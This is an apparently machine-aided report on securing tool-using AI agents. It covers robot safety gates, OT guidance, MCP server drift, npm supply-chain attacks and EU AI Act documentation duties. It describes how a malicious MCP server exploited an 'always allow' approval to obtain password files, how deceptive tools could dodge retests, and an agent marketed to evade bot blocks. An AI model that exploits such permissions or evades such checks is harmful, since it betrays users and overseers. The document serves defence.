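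The gates reduced harm for all six models, and with them four of the models caused no harm in the 13 physical tasks. This result is promising, but the sample is small. A robot that harmed something in 20% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of causing no harm in 13 runs (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). The gates also use the same written safety policy and camera images as the model they supervise, so a gap in the policy or a blocked camera could cause errors in both.

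### Guidance for industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers in a power station or waterworks. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, with the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed first. The guidance is voluntary and reports no experiments of its own.

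The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can make up plausible but false information. The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly.

The guidance sorts AI uses by their distance from the machinery. Predictive models, such as one that detects early wear in a generator, typically run near the equipment. Language models typically run in the business network, on data exported from the plant. CISA prefers connections in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access back in. The clinic could do the same by having the refrigerator's data logger send readings to the assistant, without giving the assistant any way to change the temperature.

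Where AI influences control, the agencies recommend safe operating limits, logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, and a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to practice using the fallback, because those who rely on AI can lose the skill to run the plant without it.

### Inside or outside the control loop

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a system measures something, compares it with a target and makes a correction. Speed is the simplest reason to keep language models out of this loop. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, the robot's agent spent 86.5% to 93% of its time waiting for the model. The most successful model in *From Language to Action* took 30 to 150 seconds per request. Models are getting faster, but a cheap thermostat is already fast enough for a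 refrigerator and always responds the same way to the same reading, so adding a model to the loop would add risk and no benefit.

Human supervision doesn't fully solve this. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

The case for using models anyway is strongest where conventional controllers can't do the job. On the open-ended tasks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Astra succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2.08% for the best specialised model overall. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 16.75% for the specialised model. Banning language models would mean losing their ability to handle unfamiliar objects and instructions. It would also rule out using them as reviewers, and a force limit can't replace that review because it can't recognise that the object above the water is a phone.

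These results favour letting the model choose what to do while conventional or specialised software carries out the fast and precise movements. Limits that don't rely on the model should restrict both. Where a mistake could injure someone, these limits should be in hardware. A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, provided there is time and the approval prompt shows the real effect ("−15 °C" instead of "5"). CISA's stricter position makes sense for safety decisions in critical plant, because the evidence from tabletop robots is far from sufficient to justify relaxing it.

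The clinic has little reason to let the assistant change the refrigerator's temperature, since the target should nearly always stay at 5 °C. The assistant would provide most of the benefit by reading the data logger and warning staff. If the clinic keeps set_fridge_temperature, the controller should reject any setting outside 36 to 46 °F, and the separate thermostat should be working before staff put any vaccines in the refrigerator.

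## Connections that change after approval

Suppose a company approves a translation tool after checking its operator, its description and what happens to the documents. Three months later, the operator may have rewritten the code, edited the description, sold the business or replaced the language model that does the translating. The tool still has the same name and address, so the host keeps calling it under the old approval, a situation researchers call drift.

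Many of these changes are ordinary maintenance, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Neglect can also change a connection, because security flaws go unfixed and a web address lapses if nobody renews it. Sometimes someone else takes control of the tool by buying it or stealing its password.

A neglected tool can be a convenient target for a takeover. The JavaScript package node-ipc, which passes messages between programs, had gone 21 months without an update when an account published three malicious versions in May 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026), the account was listed as a maintainer of the package but had never published a version before.

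The original owner can also change a tool deliberately once people trust it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, calls this a "rug pull" and uses the same term for takeovers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes a campaign that researchers attribute to North Korean state hackers. The group published useful-looking packages for cryptocurrency developers and kept them available while repeatedly replacing the malicious components behind them. The campaign used more than 60 packages and 300 versions over seven months.

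### When a changed tool needs new approval

The strictest rule treats any change to a tool's code as creating a new tool. It would require approval for every spelling correction, yet it would not cover some important changes. For example, the translation company's new owner could start keeping customers' documents without changing the program that customers call.

Another rule is that a tool stays the same as long as it behaves the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats two tools as equivalent if they return the same responses to a set of test requests, ignoring details such as timestamps. But this rule would count a weather tool as changed whenever its answers changed, and it would miss a translation tool that started sending documents to a stranger while its translations stayed the same.

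It seems better to start from the facts the company relied on when it approved the connection, such as who operates the tool, what it can read or change, and where the data goes. If one of these facts changes, the company should decide again, so someone needs to have written them down. This approach also helps when a tool changes in many small steps, because the reviewer can compare the current tool with the approved version instead of last week's.

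### The September 2026 census

The largest study of drift in MCP is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026). It covers the whole official registry as of August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records going back to September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's registry description, software packages and remote addresses with those of the next version, making 37,160 comparisons in total.

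In total, 4,547 servers (51.1% of the 8,900) changed at least one of these. A server can appear in several rows of the table.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |
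| Suggested program for running the package changed | 311 | 3.5% |
| Connection method changed | 84 | 0.9% |
| Package moved to a different package registry | 13 | 0.1% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes. By this definition, 40.6% of the servers drifted silently. For about 90% of those servers, the description in the registry, a blurb of at most 100 characters, had been rewritten. The model instead reads separate descriptions that the server supplies for its tools. Some of the rewrites may only correct typing errors, so 40.6% is a poor estimate of how often servers change in a way that matters.

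The 370 redirected servers, 1.7% of the whole registry, are more relevant to security. A hostname is the part of a web address that identifies the destination, such as tools.example.com. When it changes, requests go to a different place under the same registry name, and MCP does not notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan believes most of these changes were routine moves and does not claim that any was malicious, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a move from a takeover.

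Kraishan also scanned the source code of 6,699 of these servers for security weaknesses. Those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. However, a manual check confirmed only 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings. The comparison also did not adjust for the amount of code, and larger projects had far more findings. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance causes both the drift and the weaknesses, which is plausible but untested.

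A bigger limitation of the census is that the registry does not store tool definitions. An operator can change what a tool does, or the description the model reads, without the registry recording it. The census therefore overstates how often advertised changes matter and misses many of those that matter most.

#### How fast entries change

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a server reviewed at installation has typically already changed that day. But this time appears to be measured from when the server is first published, and most users probably install it later.

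Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days, from April to July 2026. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and only 3.3% changed their description. Entries also changed less often as they aged. A median of 1.465% of entries changed per day, so if the changes had fallen on servers at random, the share after 30 days would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 0.36

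The measured share was a third of that because the same servers changed repeatedly. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, while three quarters of servers never changed.

Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed, mainly because about half of the changes were on newly arrived servers, which had no history.

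### Addresses for sale

OX Security examined 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers, which shared 5,095 hostnames. Accounts differ on whether the servers came from three registries or five. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), written by OX's research lead, reports that 2.3% of the hostnames, or about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

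Anyone who bought one of those domains would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server, and could answer them. All six domains would cost at most $72 a year. The study does not show that anyone has bought one or that any agent still calls the old servers, so the danger depends on how many users those servers had.

About 23 hostnames (0.45%) led through services that make a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. These servers may go offline when somebody closes a laptop. OX also found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to computers outside the United States. A foreign location isn't a defect in itself, but a company with rules about where its data may go would need to recheck where servers are located, because an operator can move a server at any time.

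### One malicious update

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, and many programs depend on it. On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over its main developer's account published two malicious versions.

The day before, according to Techzine's *Axios npm package compromised, posing a new supply chain threat*, the attacker published a harmless package that imitated a well-known cryptography library, so that the package would have a publication history. A malicious version followed nearly 18 hours later. The new versions of Axios listed this package as a dependency but contained no malicious code of their own. Installing Axios also installed the package, which then downloaded software that gave the attacker remote control of the computer, and replaced its own files with clean ones.

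The two backdoored Axios versions were available for less than three hours. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Wiz that Axios is present in about 80% of cloud and code environments, and that the malware ran in 3% of the affected environments. Comparing Axios's list of dependencies with the previous version's would have shown a new package that Axios never used, but reading the Axios code would not have exposed the attack.

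### A permission that covered too much

A server can also exploit an old approval without changing its code. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes OX's test of this with Claude Code. A malicious server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a type of file that often contains passwords, and received it without another prompt.

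The attack worked with Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, but two newer models blocked it. The user had approved one file, but the permission covered others too. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of "always allow", and that a model's ability to detect malicious content is a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary. If so, hosts can't rely on newer models to block the attack. A host could instead limit the permission to the file or folder that the user saw in the prompt.

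### What each remedy proves

| Remedy | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The host installs the same release every time | Changes on a remote server or in dependencies |
| Signature | Who published the tool | Whether the tool is safe |
| Hash of the description | The text is the same as at approval | Changes to the code |
| Renewed approval | Someone accepted the change | Changes the host did not detect |
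| Registry listing | The server met the registry's conditions | What the server actually runs |
| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier listed | Unlisted components |
| Retesting | The tool still answers the test requests as before | Other requests and hidden side effects |

Pinning a server means telling the host to install one exact version instead of the latest. Chen and colleagues pinned 16 published servers and sent their 59 tools the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools still changed their responses. Three were weather tools with new data, and one recommended pages from Amazon's documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation, because the software they were built with accepted a range of versions of another library. Pinning every dependency would have prevented those three changes. None of the seven changes appeared malicious.

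As with an Agent Card, a signature proves who published a tool but not that the tool is safe. A missing signature can still be a useful warning. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline CLI, an AI coding assistant, that installed an unrelated agent on users' computers. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (The Hacker News, 2026). A researcher advised users to watch for the sudden absence of attestations, which are signed statements about where a package came from. Systems that verify publishers can also fail. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes such a failure at npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

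When a user approves a tool, the host can store a hash, or short fingerprint, of the tool's description and input schema, and ask for approval again if the hash changes. In practice any edit to the text changes the hash, so the host has to prepare the text in exactly the same way each time. Bharti once compared hashes without first removing extra spaces, and got 34 false alarms in 781 comparisons. MCP's July 2026 version has servers send their lists in a fixed order, which should reduce false alarms. These hashes cannot detect a change to a tool's code if its description and schema stay the same.

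Asking users to approve a connection again works only if they read the prompts, so the number of prompts matters. At Bharti's rates, a user with 20 servers would see about two changed registry entries a month, and a changed registry description less than once a month. That is manageable, although the tools' own descriptions may change more often. Kraishan recommends asking for consent again whenever a server moves to a different hostname.

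A registry listing may prove very little. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. Even a careful review of the published code can't confirm what a remote server runs, because the operator can run different code.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, can also list AI models and datasets, so a supplier could use either to disclose that it has replaced the model behind a tool. When researchers discover a malicious package, a company with these lists can quickly find which of its tools contain it.

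#### Retesting a tool

Retesting checks a tool's behaviour directly. ProbeID, by Chen and colleagues, records a tool's responses to as many as 512 test requests at approval. Later, it secretly picks some of these requests, resends them and compares the answers. If a changed tool answers differently on 5% of requests, 32 random tests have an 81% chance (1 − 0.95^32) of revealing at least one difference. The tests have to be secret because a tool designed to deceive could recognise them and return the old answers.

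The researchers also replaced some of an agent's tools with altered ones in 16 tasks. The agent received wrong values in 15 of the tasks without the check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose tests did not cover the altered behaviour. The benchmark scored every task as a success in all conditions, so a company that monitored only success rates would have missed the wrong values. Retesting is also risky for tools with side effects, since testing a payment tool makes a real payment unless the tool has a test environment.

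### Cache lifetimes and the twelve-month rule

A host that keeps a copy of a server's tool list may not detect a change until it fetches the list again. Since July 2026, servers have had to use a field called `ttlMs` to state how many milliseconds a copy may count as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this value a hint, not a guarantee, because the server may change its tools before that time is up. The server can notify the client of a change, and the client should then discard the copy, but whoever runs a malicious server has no reason to send the notice.

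*SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the rule, acknowledges that a malicious server could set an excessively long lifetime, but considers the risk minimal because clients may ignore the value. This is reasonable if the host sets its own maximum. Otherwise, the host could keep an old description while the server runs new code, and checking the description's hash would detect no change because the host never fetched the new text. MCP's official Python kit sets the lifetime to zero by default.

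MCP itself also changes. In 2025, it added a way to send several requests together and removed it one release later without warning. *SEP-2596* (Delimarsky, 2026) sets out the current policy, under which a feature must normally stay available for at least twelve months after a release marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if there is an active security risk. The old method of automatic client registration, deprecated in July 2026, should therefore remain in the specification until at least 28 July 2027.

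This gives developers time to adapt, but it covers only the protocol's features. The operator of a server can still withdraw a tool or change its behaviour overnight. A writer for the Agentic AI Foundation says the most common problem in older MCP installations is that companies have no similar policy for their own servers.

### Whether to freeze versions

A developer who had pinned Axios to the previous version would not have installed the malware, but pinning also keeps out fixes. Anyone who pinned Google's database tool before Google fixed the request-forgery flaw that Mohiuddin reported would still have that flaw. In Kraishan's census, servers with archived code had 1.52 times the odds of a high-severity finding, after adjustment for size, age and popularity. Of the servers that still used MCP's deprecated connection method, 44.2% had such a finding, compared with 12.3% of those that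 used its replacement. These are raw scanner results, but they don't support the idea that old code is safer.

A short delay before updating is often better than a permanent freeze. The malicious versions of Axios lasted less than three hours and the Cline release about eight, so a rule to wait three days before installing an update would have avoided both. The rule would not have helped against the North Korean campaign, which lasted seven months. If everyone waited, attacks might take longer to discover. However, a security firm discovered the Axios attack, and such firms can examine new releases without waiting for users to install them.

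The delay should not apply to urgent security fixes, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Someone should review and install these fixes promptly. With a remote server, the customer can't freeze the version or delay updates, because the operator updates it for everyone at once. The customer can still retest the tool and limit the data it receives.

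## What the law requires and what developers publish

A company that connects to a remote tool depends on other companies for basic facts about it, such as who operates it and which model it uses. In the European Union, the AI Act sets some of what those companies must document and who receives it. The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, though it calls its thinking on them preliminary.

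The most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used, in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Suppose a software company sells an employer an assistant that ranks job applicants. The assistant uses another company's language model, reads CVs, searches the web and books interviews in the employer's calendar. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

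| Text | Who writes | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Provider of the high-risk system | Authorities and certifying bodies | Outside hardware, software and AI systems; versions; architecture; security |
| Article 13 | Provider of the high-risk system | Deployers | Limits, human oversight, updates and logs |
| Article 25 | Provider and supplier, jointly | Each other | Information, access and help that the provider needs |
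| Annex XII | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on the model | How the model works with outside hardware and software |
| Code of Practice, Measure 10.1 | Providers of the most capable models, if they signed | The EU's AI Office, on request | How the model is built into AI systems |

### Documents for authorities and deployers

Under point 1(b) of Annex IV to the EU AI Act, the provider describes how its system interacts with outside hardware, software and AI systems, including any it "can be used to interact with". The provider also lists the versions of relevant software and firmware and any update requirements (point 1(c)), explains how the software components feed into one another (point 2(c)), and describes the system's cybersecurity measures (point 2(h)).

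For the recruitment assistant, a useful document would give the calendar connector's version, explain how search results can affect a ranking, and describe what prevents a hidden instruction in a CV from moving the applicant to the top. Smaller companies may give the same information on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up.

These documents are for authorities, so the employer may never see them. The employer does get instructions for use, and *Article 13* lists their minimum contents, including human oversight measures, maintenance and software updates, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. No item is specifically about outside tools. The closest one requires the instructions to state known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy or cybersecurity, which should include any connection that brings in text from strangers.

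### What the model's developer has to pass on

The software company also needs information about the model it uses. Under point 1(d) of *Annex XII*, the model's provider describes how the model interacts, or can be used to interact, with external hardware or software. Point 2(a) covers the technical means of building the model into a system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools. The host and every tool are outside the model, so these points cover all of tool use. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish much of this information in their developer guides.

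The annex's minimum list, however, has no item for test results, so a model provider could explain exactly how to connect a tool without reporting how often hostile text from that tool misleads the model. The underlying duty is somewhat broader. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("The European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement") explains that it extends to the model's capabilities and limits. A provider that left out a serious known weakness would therefore be taking a legal risk.

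Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which dates from July 2025. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A model's ability to use tools can help put it in this group.

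Under Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter, a signatory keeps a detailed description of how its model is built into AI systems, as far as it knows, which the AI Office can request. A developer that also offers the product can describe the whole arrangement, but one that only sells access to its model may know little about its customers' tools.

### Agreements with suppliers of tools

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

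Many MCP servers are open source, so a provider that builds on one may have to establish the facts about it without its developer's help. It is less clear that the open-source exemption applies to a company that runs such a server as a paid service.

It is also hard to get a written agreement from a search company whose search engine the assistant contacts only while running. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the company may not know a high-risk system is using its service. Schnurr proposes that suppliers have duties only if they have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect what it needs from its own suppliers. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, but this would not help a supplier that markets its product for such uses.

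The proposal would spare ordinary web services from rules meant for recruitment and medical software. But Article 25 covers tools that are "used or integrated" in the system, and a search engine that the assistant consults about every applicant is surely used. Schnurr bases the narrower reading partly on a recital, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, which mentions inputs "incorporated by the provider". A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Providers would also get the least information about the tools they are least familiar with.

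Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank on regulation. CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the project and could benefit from lighter duties, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

Schnurr's other main suggestion is more convincing. The more a supplier's product affects the system's risks, the more information the provider could request. The search company, whose results influence the ranking, would have to provide more information than the calendar company, whose software only books the interview.

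#### When the deployer becomes the provider

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without developing anything, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants changes the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer then has to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give the employer access for testing. The developer has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

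The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the developer's examples or marketing promoted them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

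### When the duties apply

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules, including Annex IV and Articles 13 and 25.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI within regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

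The duties for general-purpose models are already in force, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent requests for information late that month, and Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

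The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, but the final law has fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

Systems that reach the market before these dates are mostly exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. According to the law firm Cooley, this exemption applies by type and model, so a company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. If the recruitment assistant went on sale in 2027, it might therefore lack an Annex IV document for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

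The Omnibus also made breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25 punishable. Once these duties apply, a large company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the product categories to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on technical documentation and instructions, but they need not reflect Article 25. The maker of an AI-controlled factory robot may therefore have no comparable right to a written agreement with its tool suppliers.

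### What the texts leave open

#### How much detail

Annex IV doesn't specify whether a provider should describe the recruitment assistant's connections in one sentence stating that it supports MCP or in a page on each tool. But the documentation has to let authorities assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. One sentence is probably enough for a tool that only returns the date, but not for one that can change a ranking or bring in hostile text.

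The amount of detail also depends on what counts as part of the system. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft guidelines on classification treat components that jointly influence a decision as one system. By that test, the web search would be part of the recruitment assistant if its results affect the ranking, but the calendar probably would not be. However, this test is for deciding whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission could draw the line for documentation elsewhere.

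Who counts as the deployer depends on who is responsible for the system's use. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on transparency, under which being a deployer "does not necessarily require technical control". An employer that decides to use the assistant, and how, can therefore be its deployer even if it can't change any of the assistant's tools.

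#### Tools that users add

The employer may later install an MCP server that sends rejection letters. If this is a "substantial modification", the employer takes on the provider's duties. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

If the provider planned for tools of this kind and assessed them, the employer can add one and remain a deployer. If the provider never considered them, and letters now go out without a person checking the ranking, the change probably counts as substantial. Providers therefore have a reason to describe the kinds of tools that customers may add, since customers will want to avoid becoming providers.

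Many additions are harder to classify. An employer might install a tool that seems harmless but that nobody foresaw, and without an assessment the employer can't be sure that the system still complies. The Act is unclear about who must document such a tool. A provider can reduce the problem through its instructions for use, which deployers of high-risk systems must follow. For example, the instructions could permit only listed tools, or only tools that can't send messages.

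#### Updates to someone else's tool

Point 6 of Annex IV covers relevant changes "made by the provider". If the search company replaces the model that selects its results, the recruitment assistant may rank applicants differently even though its provider has changed nothing. The duty to list software versions doesn't help much if the search company publishes no version number.

The Act's rules on monitoring after sale fit this case better. They require the provider to collect data on how the system performs in use, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. A provider could meet this duty partly by retesting outside tools, but the Act doesn't specify how often. Any written agreement with a supplier could also require advance notice of changes.

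The Commission planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Providers of tool-using systems need guidance on these two subjects most.

### Standards and rules elsewhere

A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to Data Protection Report, three of the planned standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for public comment as drafts in May 2026, and most of the others were still in preparation. Judging by their titles, none of the three is specifically about connections to tools, though the cybersecurity standard should be relevant.

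The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products. The Omnibus lets a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in that law count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

The Omnibus also added a list of codes that certifying bodies use to state which types of AI they can assess. One code is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, including "agentic AI". Another covers generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models, so it is unclear which code applies to an agent built on a language model.

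NIST, the US federal standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers security, identity and the ability of agents to work together. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model. The report covers topics such as intended uses and restrictions, but the law does not list external tools as a separate item.

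South Korea's AI Basic Act, which also took effect in January 2026, is closer to the EU's high-risk rules. It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to keep documents on their safety measures.

### What developers had published by the end of 2025

The AI Agent Index shows how much developers disclosed before most of these rules applied. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information on each of 30 products (12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks), using material public by 31 December 2025. They read documentation and tried demonstrations but did not run experiments on the products.

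| Finding | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP | 20 |
| Supports A2A | 6 |
| Publishes stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Gives no clear statement of its conduct on the web | 16 |
| Documents sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 |
| Has a system card specific to the agent | 4 |

All six products with A2A were business platforms. The counts for both protocols have probably risen since then.

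The identifiers in the table are a published range of network addresses and a fixed name that the agent sends to each website. Another six products sent a name resembling the ordinary Chrome browser's, from addresses like those of a home or office. Website owners could hardly distinguish these agents from human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent added a cryptographic signature to its requests, which is much harder to imitate than a name.

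An agent's conduct on the web includes whether it obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors to a website may access, and how it handles tests meant to keep bots out. The developers of six products stated that their crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, obey the file, but agents that carry out a user's task often ignore it. One developer, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past systems that block bots.

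Developers documented sandboxing mainly for programming tools and browser agents. For seven of the 13 business platforms, they described safeguards that customers could set up, but no isolation. This leaves customers to do much of the work of securing the agent, though they may know less about it than the platform's developer does. Staufer and colleagues also found four products that could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them.

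A system card is a developer's report on the tests and risks of a model or product. The four products with an agent-specific card were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study, however, Staufer and colleagues count only two dedicated cards, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The count of four may include cards that cover both an agent and its model.

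Most of the missing information was about safety. The researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty (56%). If both counts use the same definition, only 92 of the other 1,110 entries were empty (about 8%), so developers could evidently document their products when they wanted to. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety categories.

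Some newer system cards include more information about tools. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists separate attack rates for each type of interface. These results help a company choose a model, but they cover only the tools in the developer's tests.

### Missing documents and private documents

A document may exist even if its entry in the Index is empty. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm its absence. A company might test its agent thoroughly but share the results only with business customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers searched in English and Mandarin, so they could also have missed documents in other languages.

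The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct or complete their entries, but only 23% responded and only four gave substantive comments. A company with good test results also has a commercial reason to publish them. An empty entry is therefore some evidence that the work was never done, but the evidence is weak because a company may have many other reasons to ignore an academic's email or keep quiet about its security.

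EU law will not necessarily make these documents public. The Annex IV documentation goes to authorities, the Annex XII information goes to companies that build on a model, and the AI Office receives the description under Measure 10.1 only if it asks for it. A developer could comply with all three and still have empty entries in the Index. The instructions for use are the most likely to become public, because every deployer of a high-risk system receives them.

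The high-risk rules could still apply to many products like those in the Index, all 30 of which are general-purpose agents. Under the draft guidelines, a developer that presents such an agent as suitable for any task would have to either exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently or treat the agent as high-risk. If the Commission keeps this rule, some developers will have to describe their agents' connections in detail by December 2027, and others will probably narrow what they claim their agents can do.

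## What a record of an interface should contain

An interface record describes what a single connection does, what it permits, which assumptions it depends on and what could go wrong. Most of the documents that EU law requires describe a whole AI system or model instead. The clinic would keep six records, one per connection, plus an entry for each dangerous combination of tools.

### Four readers

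An interface record has four readers: the model that calls the tool, the deployer who decides whether to connect it, the auditor who checks the claims, and the person who investigates an incident.

The model needs the least text. According to *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), a tool's entry should give the model what the tool does, when to use it, which inputs it needs, what side effects may occur and how to handle errors. The entry also has to be short. Wang and colleagues include both completeness and concision among their quality criteria, although adding detail makes an entry longer. Accuracy matters more here than in older software documentation. As Shi and colleagues point out, people can sometimes use experience to make up for a poor description of an app, whereas a model may act on the description without anyone checking it first.

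The deployer, here the clinic's office manager, wants to know who runs the tool, what it could cost and which limits the clinic can set. The auditor wants evidence for each answer, and so treats the tool author's description mainly as something to test.

An investigator needs to know the state of the interface at the time of an incident. For this, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the tool's version, the actions it made possible, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. The paper also recommends linking to archived copies of public documentation, since the live page may describe a newer version.

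One text can't serve all four. If the clinic's vaccines froze, the investigator would want the controller's firmware version, the full log and the name of the person who approved the change. If the tool description contained all this, the model would have to process it in every session, and an outsider could trick the model into revealing it. But the investigator would learn almost nothing from a description short enough for the model.

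The clinic can keep one set of fields and give each reader an extract instead of writing four documents. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted something similar for whole agents, a card where executives could look up ownership and overall risk, and developers and security staff could find the details for technical assessments.

### The fields

Each field in the table records the answer to one question. The last column shows whether software can enforce the answer, a test can check it, or the reader has to trust whoever wrote it.

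| Field | Question | Enforce, test or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and owners | Who runs the tool, who answers for it, and who maintains the record? | Trust, though a signature can confirm the publisher |
| Purpose | What is the connection for, and what is it not for? | Trust |
| Version | What exactly did the clinic approve? | Enforce for local software; trust for remote servers |
| Inputs, outputs and units | What does each value mean? | Enforce the format and range; test the units |
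| Effects | What does a call change or send out, including anything the author did not declare? | Test |
| Authority | Who permits which actions, up to what limit and until when? | Enforce |
| Returned content | Who could have written what comes back? | Trust the judgement of the source; enforce the label |
| Forbidden combinations | Which tools must not work together, or only under a rule? | Enforce |
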